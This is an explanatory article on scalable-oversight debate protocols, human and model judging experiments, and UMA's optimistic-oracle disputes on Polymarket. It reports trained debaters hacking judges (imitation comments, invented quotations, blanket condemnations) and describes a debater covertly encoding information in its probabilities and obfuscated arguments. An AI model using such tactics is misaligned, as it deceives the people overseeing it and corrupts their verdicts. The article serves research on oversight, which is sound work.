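Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice says this is too high. If the probabilities he then gives the sub-claims imply only 60%, Alice wins 0.3 times the stake for that round. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover everything she lost earlier.

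Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, since each is equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent because the ten sub-claims can't all be true. If Alice picks one sub-claim and obfuscates again in the same way, Bob gives each of the ten new sub-claims a 99% chance. Alice can't predict the direction of his errors, so on average she wins nothing, and she would have done better by answering honestly.

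Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob always exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. Their proof starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability, then adjusts these probabilities whenever Alice's strategy could be used to tell them apart from the truth. The number of adjustments doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are. However, each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure, and training would have to find Bob another way. The bound on his computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice can only split a claim into a few parts at a time.

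### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Now suppose Alice is honest and knows that all ten sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can still give the main claim a probability of zero, then say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. An honest Bob gave the same figures against the obfuscated argument. The dishonest Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, which leaves Alice little to win. The protocol can't distinguish her delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one, so she loses with both.

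An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10. If an argument concludes that a drug works because most studies support it, and two thirds do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. The mistake in the 2025 theorem was in its definition of stability, which used the probability of each sub-claim given the others rather than its overall probability.

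Stability matters for usefulness rather than safety. Without it, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but Alice may be unable to win with true ones. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Barnes replied under their post that the technical work was impressive but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views, given that it protects the judge against false arguments. Barnes answered that the difficulty had always been telling some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that the new protocol didn't solve her original examples. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be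 obfuscated.

She thought the problem might still be manageable if obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in practice, or if honest debaters usually have a compact and stable alternative. She thought the human debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. If neither is true, someone would have to design a protocol that recognises when debaters could easily find a flaw if there were one. For example, a long mathematical proof can be unstable and still deserve trust if the debaters can quickly tell whether any proposed lemma is true.

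Irving agreed with her assessment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscation. He thought many earlier experiments had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. In reply to another reader, he added that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

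In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. The models ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving uninformative answers. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But they used small models, starting with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. They also trained the estimator directly on the correct answers to sub-claims, supplied by larger models. The protocol is meant for cases where nobody has those answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether it would work as designed.

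### Picking a part at random

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in 2026. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but now she states an answer to each. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or dispute one of the sub-claims. The process repeats on that sub-claim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly.

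Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If at most half actually do, she has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counts as support, the chance that her sub-claim about it is false is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. With 99 papers, Alice would count 66 as support, and at least 17 of those sub-claims would be false. Sixteen independent picks would miss all the false ones only about 1% of the time.

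If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false claim would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object, without checking them, that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. Alice then loses even if all 50 papers do support her.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability. Bob gives every sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims. For 66 papers out of 99, Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. For 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

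Bob then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, but not which of them are false.

If there are d levels of sub-claims, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of following a false claim down to a false answer that a person can judge. The number of debates needed to catch a lie therefore grows with ρᵈ. Checking every branch would mean examining qᵈ answers, which is 99³ = 970,299 if there are 99 sub-claims at each of three levels. The table shows how much a stable argument helps.

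| How the conclusion depends on 99 sub-claims | ρ | ρ³ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says two thirds are | 4 | 64 |
| A majority must be true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 |

With a 1 in 64 chance per debate, catching a false claim with 99% probability would take about 293 debates, each ending with one human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. The new protocol therefore needs much less computation but more human judgements.

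### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on these problems. If even the best way of breaking down a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, any reliable method needs a number of queries proportional to ρᵈ. This count includes the questions that the judge puts to people and those that Bob answers himself by predicting human judgement. For ρ = 4 and three levels, a method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 queries. With fewer, there is always some set of answers that the method is likely to miss and whose reversal would change the conclusion.

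The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that human judgement is a black box. Classical interactive proofs achieve more because they can use a description of the computation, such as a rollup's public program. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the same way, although a weaker assumption about how people judge might lead to better protocols.

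Their protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate by giving both players a dominant strategy, which works whatever the other player does. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. Bob can beat any dishonest Alice, but the strategy he needs depends on hers. When training changes Alice, Bob has to adapt, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the new protocol, Bob can use the same sampling rule against every Alice, and an honest Alice beats every Bob if her argument is sufficiently stable and she can solve all its sub-claims.

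Rollup bisection has this property too, since an honest party can rerun the computation and report what it finds. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but they offer no experiments. Their guarantee applies to each question, while the earlier protocol only ensures that honesty is the better strategy on average over many questions.

### How many questions have stable arguments?

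Nobody seems to have measured this. The most promising candidates for stable arguments are empirical questions with a large body of evidence, such as whether a drug works. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025, using their earlier definition, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument. But a judge would need a way to tell whether the evidence is independent. If 66 papers all rely on the same faulty dataset, counting them gives a stable argument for a false conclusion. The argument goes wrong because it relies on the rule that most papers are right, which the protocol assumes.

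Many of the tasks that motivate scalable oversight look less promising. A contract may need every clause to be sound, so an argument that checks 200 clauses has a ρ of 200. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in state laws. A single security hole can likewise make a large program unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could support its code with many tests, so that the argument for the code doesn't depend on any one test. This should work better for ordinary bugs than for a flaw designed to pass the tests. For mathematical sub-claims, they suggest requiring proofs that the proof-checking language Lean can verify, and leaving only the less exact claims to debate.

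Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) are more optimistic in *How to Avoid Debate*, arguing that because people make mistakes, a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. An overseer could add redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people. That would help with random errors in judgement, but some conclusions would still depend on a single answer. For example, one bad clause can make a whole contract bad, however many lawyers read each clause.

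Robustness also makes the second debater less necessary, because it lets a verifier spot-check a single prover's answers. But Chen and colleagues' method requires a description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can break down her claims as the debate proceeds. Debate therefore seems most useful for arguments that are stable but too large or open-ended to lay out in advance.

Even stable arguments take a lot of work if they have many levels. With ρ = 4 and twenty levels, ρᵈ is about 1.1 trillion, the number of steps in the rollup example that bisection settled in forty halvings. The new protocols also wouldn't save any work on a computation like the rollup's. Each half must be correct for the whole to be correct, so ρ and q are both 2, and ρᵈ equals the total number of steps. Rollups don't need stability because their challengers can tell which half is wrong.

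In 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate. By 2025, Barnes thought that cases without such an argument might be relatively rare, though she still considered examples easy to give. For instance, a model that learned to translate without seeing translated texts may get a sentence's meaning right without having any argument for it that a person could follow. Pfau proposed testing how often debaters can find stable arguments by asking them whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not, so a dishonest debater could offer a different, equally valid proof. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

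## Who settles the last step: programs and fallible judges

Narrowing a dispute to one step helps only if the referee gets that step right. On a rollup, the referee is a program that executes the step, so persuasion can't change the ruling. The honest side wins every time unless the program has a bug. In AI debate, a person or a weaker model judges the last step, and a debater can learn to exploit the judge's usual mistakes.

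Holland and colleagues describe a version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for varying human answers. In it, the judge settles a dispute over a mechanical step by running that step, just as a rollup contract would, and asks people only when a step calls for their judgement. A dishonest debater therefore does best to hide its false claim in a step that people have to judge.

A judge can also miss a flaw that a debater has already pointed out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In eleven of the twelve debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. In six of the twelve about general knowledge, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest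 debater had chosen the reading that suited it.

### Errors that more judges do not fix

Suppose each person has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of everyone else. A majority of eleven people is then right about 92% of the time, and a larger group does better. But if the question touches on a common misconception and each person has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right about 8% of the time, and adding judges makes the wrong answer more likely. Doubly-efficient debate treats the share of people who say "yes" as the truth, so it averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

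The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several sources of systematic error, including people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Winning by exploiting such errors is called judge hacking. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. However, a bigger jury will not remove a bias that the jurors share. The paper also argues that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards, not just on average. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the paper in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

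A low error rate among human judges is misleading if a debater can steer the debate toward questions they get wrong. If people would get 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, a debater who can choose the questions has 10,000 errors to exploit and may need only one. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that trained debaters might concentrate their questions on strange cases, most of which fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. The stable arguments of prover-estimator debate are also vulnerable, because they tolerate a small chance of error in each sub-claim but not sub-claims chosen because people nearly always misjudge them. On a rollup, a dishonest party gains nothing by steering the dispute toward a particular step, because the contract executes every step correctly.

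UK AISI proposes a partial remedy, which assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overwrite human answers however he likes on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. To keep Bob consistent, a saved copy of him decides whether to overwrite each answer, and the judge uses a random sample of questions to check that the copy doesn't overwrite too many.

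The remedy depends on which questions the fraction refers to, such as those people normally face or those trained debaters put to them. A reader of the post objected that the questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overwrite every answer Alice needs, even if she is right. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. A reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams of experts with more time, or raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it a little, though the second approach sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

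### How well people judge debates

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who start with the wrong belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. About half the participants held a general belief that favoured the true statements on their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and the other half held the opposite belief.

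Each participant chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued their assigned sides in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They wrote each round at the same time, so neither had the advantage of replying last. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements, whether true or false, and the participant could question it. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. The table also shows results for AI models that judged the same debates without being told to hold any particular belief.

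| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of people, debate and vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
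| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read debates improved by a statistically significant amount, with or without voting. GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were also statistically significant. However, people in the individual debate condition started ten points below those in the consultancy condition, which left them more room to improve. In another condition, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They got 58.4% right, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing.

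Voting probably added less than the table suggests. Carro and colleagues grouped answers they had already collected instead of recruiting new groups to vote. The individuals in that pool were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so weighting their votes by confidence added only about four points. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right more often (75% of the time), but they accounted for only 27.6% of the judgments.

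These results provide little evidence about judge hacking, because the debaters had not trained against the judges and could not choose what to argue. The questions required unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no subject experts checked the statements. Even with weighted voting, about a third of the verdicts were wrong. Training can average out such errors if they are random, but a debater can learn any pattern in them.

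Debate has also helped people on subjects where they hold stronger views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved human judgement by 4 to 10% more than consultancy did, and it helped both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs. AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

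Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for patterns in human error that a debater could exploit. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later turns to use one of four manipulative devices: anchoring the reader on early information, fallacious reasoning, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four devices were similar, but none was statistically significant on its own.

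Speaking order mattered more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say which side had used a device, and those who could were less likely than the rest to choose that side. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Directing judges towards such evidence might therefore help, but nobody has shown that it would, since better judges may simply notice physical evidence more often.

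Two features of the design probably made manipulation look more effective than it would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these tricks, but not how much a good opponent could protect them.

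### Juries of models

Some blockchain systems let token holders vote on questions that no program can answer. AI oversight can likewise use a jury of models, which are cheap enough to make large juries practical. But a jury can correct individual errors only if its members make different ones, and AI models often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries judged 89.61% of answers correctly, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. Using larger models from different companies does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a model built for such decisions. The median verdict of three higher-tier language models matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them.

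Carro and colleagues found a similar problem in panels of AI judges. They told each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any method. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

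Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve panels of seven identical ones. This tentatively supports the argument for diverse juries. The judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and assigned persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels. The judges were told to hold certain beliefs, and some of their mistakes may have come from following those instructions too faithfully.

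### Training a model against a fixed judge

None of the debaters so far in this comparison of judges were trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including answers that are convincing but incorrect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this problem in models trained on their own verdicts without reference answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent could prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where one model's verdicts serve as another's training reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen.

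The trained model wrote a solution as Alice and, as Bob, a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. The team asked the judge eight times, rewarded Alice with the share of verdicts in her favour and gave Bob the rest. For this version, they used the true answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained a second version with Alice but without Bob, and a third directly on the true answers.

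Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when training used only the judge, without Bob, and 77.3% when it used true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and her own accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer, and Alice remained near her peak. Avoiding the later decline may matter more than the two extra points of peak accuracy, because nobody could tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

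Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop the same tricks when Bob was there, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In the debate runs, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train Alice, so slower learning may explain part of the difference.

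Bob needed restrictions too. Without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions did not help, since his reward still depended on getting them rejected.

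The problem got worse when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the extra round did not make the debate more honest, as Alice also started using capital letters and accusing Bob.

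In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to recognise correct solutions accurately, but progressed slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge. His advantage over the judge was therefore of limited use while the judge remained stubborn or inconsistent. A rollup challenger doesn't have this problem, because the contract accepts a correct one-step proof even if the challenger would have explained it badly.

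### Why critics took over in a similar experiment

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics problems, but their critics learned to exploit the judge (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). In the longest version of their game, the proposer gives a solution, the critic responds, the proposer replies and the critic has the last word. The proposer's accuracy rose over training and, with the weaker of two judges, ended up between the accuracy reached with no critic and the accuracy reached with true answers.

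After the first 50 training steps, however, the weaker judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it began by agreeing with the proposer and called the solution incorrect only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

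The proposer could keep improving because training compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above average. With this method, even a judge that rejects almost everything can provide a useful signal, provided it rejects wrong solutions slightly more often than correct ones. A system that relies on the critic to flag bad answers after training would need more than that, because a critic that flags every answer doesn't help users tell which ones are bad.

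| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Hard, with much left to learn | Easier, and mostly solved before training |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words per critique | 768 tokens per turn, several hundred words |
| Last word in main game | Critic | Critic |
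| Judge during training | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the models and problems. They think Wells and colleagues' debaters could already solve and judge most of the problems, so the team had to weaken the debaters by limiting their reasoning. Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only by getting solutions rejected, has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements simultaneously.

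But in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had the same one-sided incentive and also spoke last, so those rules alone can't explain the difference. The much tighter word limit probably explains part of it, since critics dominated in the Google DeepMind experiments when they had no limit. The strength of the judge probably mattered too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues showed results from only one random seed and warned against drawing strong conclusions.

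It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the ones that scored best. Adding rounds of debate reduced judge hacking, but optimising the critic as well as the proposer brought no measurable benefit. But Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because selecting from a model's existing responses can't reveal strategies it would discover only through training.

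These experiments test whether criticism helps a judge, but not whether narrowing a dispute does, because the judge had to rule on the whole solution rather than a single disputed step. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a solution with a reasoning error can still have the right final answer, so a judge who notices the error may have to solve the problem anyway. A weak judge might do better with one isolated step. It might also do worse on questions of value or taste, which, unlike mathematical problems, have no exact answer to check against.

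### What a debater can convey besides the answer

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may have used the debate to influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues distinguish two objectives. The task objective is what the protocol rewards, such as winning. A latent objective is anything else the debater might want, such as giving the judge a certain impression of a subject that isn't under debate. The debater picks the strategy that best serves its latent objective from those that give it a high enough chance of winning. Holland and colleagues call this task-admissible latent optimisation.

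The main example is a debater that encodes information in its stated probabilities. Suppose it encodes a hidden fact in a debate with a million steps on which people are evenly divided, raising each probability by 0.1 percentage points if the fact is true and lowering it by the same amount if not. With K equal to 1, these shifts are small enough for the debater to win anyway. The expected number of "yes" entries becomes 501,000 or 499,000, while chance typically moves the total by about 500. Someone who knew the code could guess the fact correctly from the count about 98% of the time. With shifts half as large, the debater would need four times as many steps to convey the fact as reliably.

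A person is unlikely to decode such a signal unaided, and Holland and colleagues measure only how much information is available, whether or not the judge notices it. A debater has simpler options, such as choosing which true claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. For example, in a debate about whether a drug lowers blood pressure, it could argue correctly that the drug works while selecting evidence that also leads the judge to believe the drug is safe. Liu and colleagues found an effect of speaking order, which suggests that presentation could matter in practice, although nobody in that experiment was pursuing a hidden aim.

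In the problem Holland and colleagues describe, a debater has freedom because there are several acceptable ways to win. An honest party in a rollup dispute lacks that freedom because it has only one correct hash to post at each point. The contract also records only who was right, so nothing else about the dispute can affect what the contract does later. Holland and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their account. Their proposed check for persistent discrepancies would not stop a debater from choosing among claims that are all true.

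## Disputes settled by human vote in optimistic oracles

Some blockchain applications depend on facts that no contract can compute, such as who won an election. An oracle is a service that reports such facts to a blockchain. (Debate theorists use the same word for their black box of human judgement.) An optimistic oracle, like a rollup, accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. But no program can execute the last step of a dispute about the outside world, so people vote on the answer.

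UMA runs an optimistic oracle that Polymarket uses to decide who gets paid. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on questions such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by a certain date. Shares in the right answer end up worth a dollar each, and the rest are worth nothing.

### How UMA settles a question

UMA describes the process in its documentation, and UMA's *FAQs* add the voting rules. On Polymarket it works like this:

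1. Polymarket posts a question, along with written rules for settling it.
2. Once the answer seems clear, a proposer posts it with a bond. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives the bond as $750 and the reward for an unchallenged answer as $2.
3. During a challenge period, usually between two hours and two days, anyone can dispute the answer by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
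4. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote.
5. People who have staked (locked up) UMA tokens vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. The options are "yes", "no", "unknown" (which splits the money evenly) and "too early".
6. An answer wins if it gets at least 65% of all staked tokens. Otherwise the vote moves to another round. A successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond. Anyone who missed the vote or chose a losing answer forfeits 0.1% of their stake to the majority.

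UMA has no answer key, so it treats the majority's choice as correct. It relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. That answer is often the truth, but not always. A voter who is 80% sure that the answer is "yes" but 90% sure that most tokens will go to "no" can expect to earn more by voting "no". Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, argues that such decisions aren't arbitration, because the system rewards people for predicting the majority instead of reaching their own judgement.

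The penalty for voting with the minority is also small. Someone with $100,000 staked loses $100, which may be far less than they have bet on the market. UMA relies mainly on the price of its token to deter corruption. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stakes, and UMA expects the price to collapse in that time if they approve a false answer. This should work best against blatant lies, because the price may hardly move if a ruling is merely questionable.

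### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, traders in a market worth about $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The price of "yes" implied a 9% chance on 24 March and 100% on 25 March, although there was no official agreement, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. The market settled as "yes" that day.

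CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. If the 65% threshold applied then, many other token holders must also have voted "yes". They may have misread the news or expected the largest holder's side to win.

The question was fairly clear, and "too early" would have been a safe answer with a week left. Polymarket conceded that the result went "against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

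### The suit market

The next big dispute was over what counts as a suit. On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he wore a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt to a NATO summit. The Defiant reported that the BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, but UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar one was not. Others objected that the jacket and trousers didn't match and that he wore no tie.

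The question went to a vote three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Date of dispute | "Yes" | "No" | "Too early" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 June | 7.26% | 0% | 92.74% |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 0.24% | 93.76% |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 93.25% | 1.30% |

"Too early" here meant that he had not yet worn a suit. The market settled as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million in trading. Traders were in effect betting on what UMA's voters would call a suit. Most expected UMA to follow its earlier rulings, so "yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final stretch.

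Voters in the Ukraine market approved an answer that the available evidence contradicted. In the suit market, everyone had seen the same photographs, and better evidence would not have settled the argument. Concentrated voting is also a weaker explanation for a 93% result than for a close one, although the percentages measure shares of tokens, not of people.

The reward for agreement may have contributed to both results. After the May ruling, a voter who thought the June outfit was a suit still had a financial reason to vote that it wasn't. Voters could also choose "unknown" in the final vote, arguably a reasonable answer to a question with no agreed definition. It received only 0.02% of the vote, and anyone who chose it when the majority did not would have paid the penalty.

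### Limits on proposers, and clarifications

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a new contract that lets Polymarket restrict who may propose answers. The governance proposal, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), also made it easier for Polymarket to control bonds and challenge periods in its own markets. Anyone can still dispute an answer, and token holders still have the final vote.

The first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), these addresses had made 96% of all proposals in the previous three months and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Other people had encouraged some newcomers to post wrong answers, then disputed those answers to collect part of the bond.

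Enforcement began on 5 September. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes over the next month than in August. By November, UMA had relaxed the entry requirement from twenty recent proposals to five, still with 95% accuracy, and the list had grown to 177 addresses. These figures suggest the list kept out careless proposers. But "accurate" presumably means an answer matched the final settlement, so the figures can't show whether the settlements were right. The list did nothing about concentrated votes or vague questions.

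Polymarket tries to reduce ambiguity by publishing clarifications, often before or during a dispute. It now rarely refunds losing bettors, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*. Clarifications can help voters, but they give the company a lot of power if it writes them after the event.

A clarification can matter a great deal, as it did in a Polymarket market on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) quotes a bulletin in which Polymarket told voters that confirmation from outside the market's timeframe "does not qualify". The market settled as "no" despite the sale.

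### Disputes in 2026

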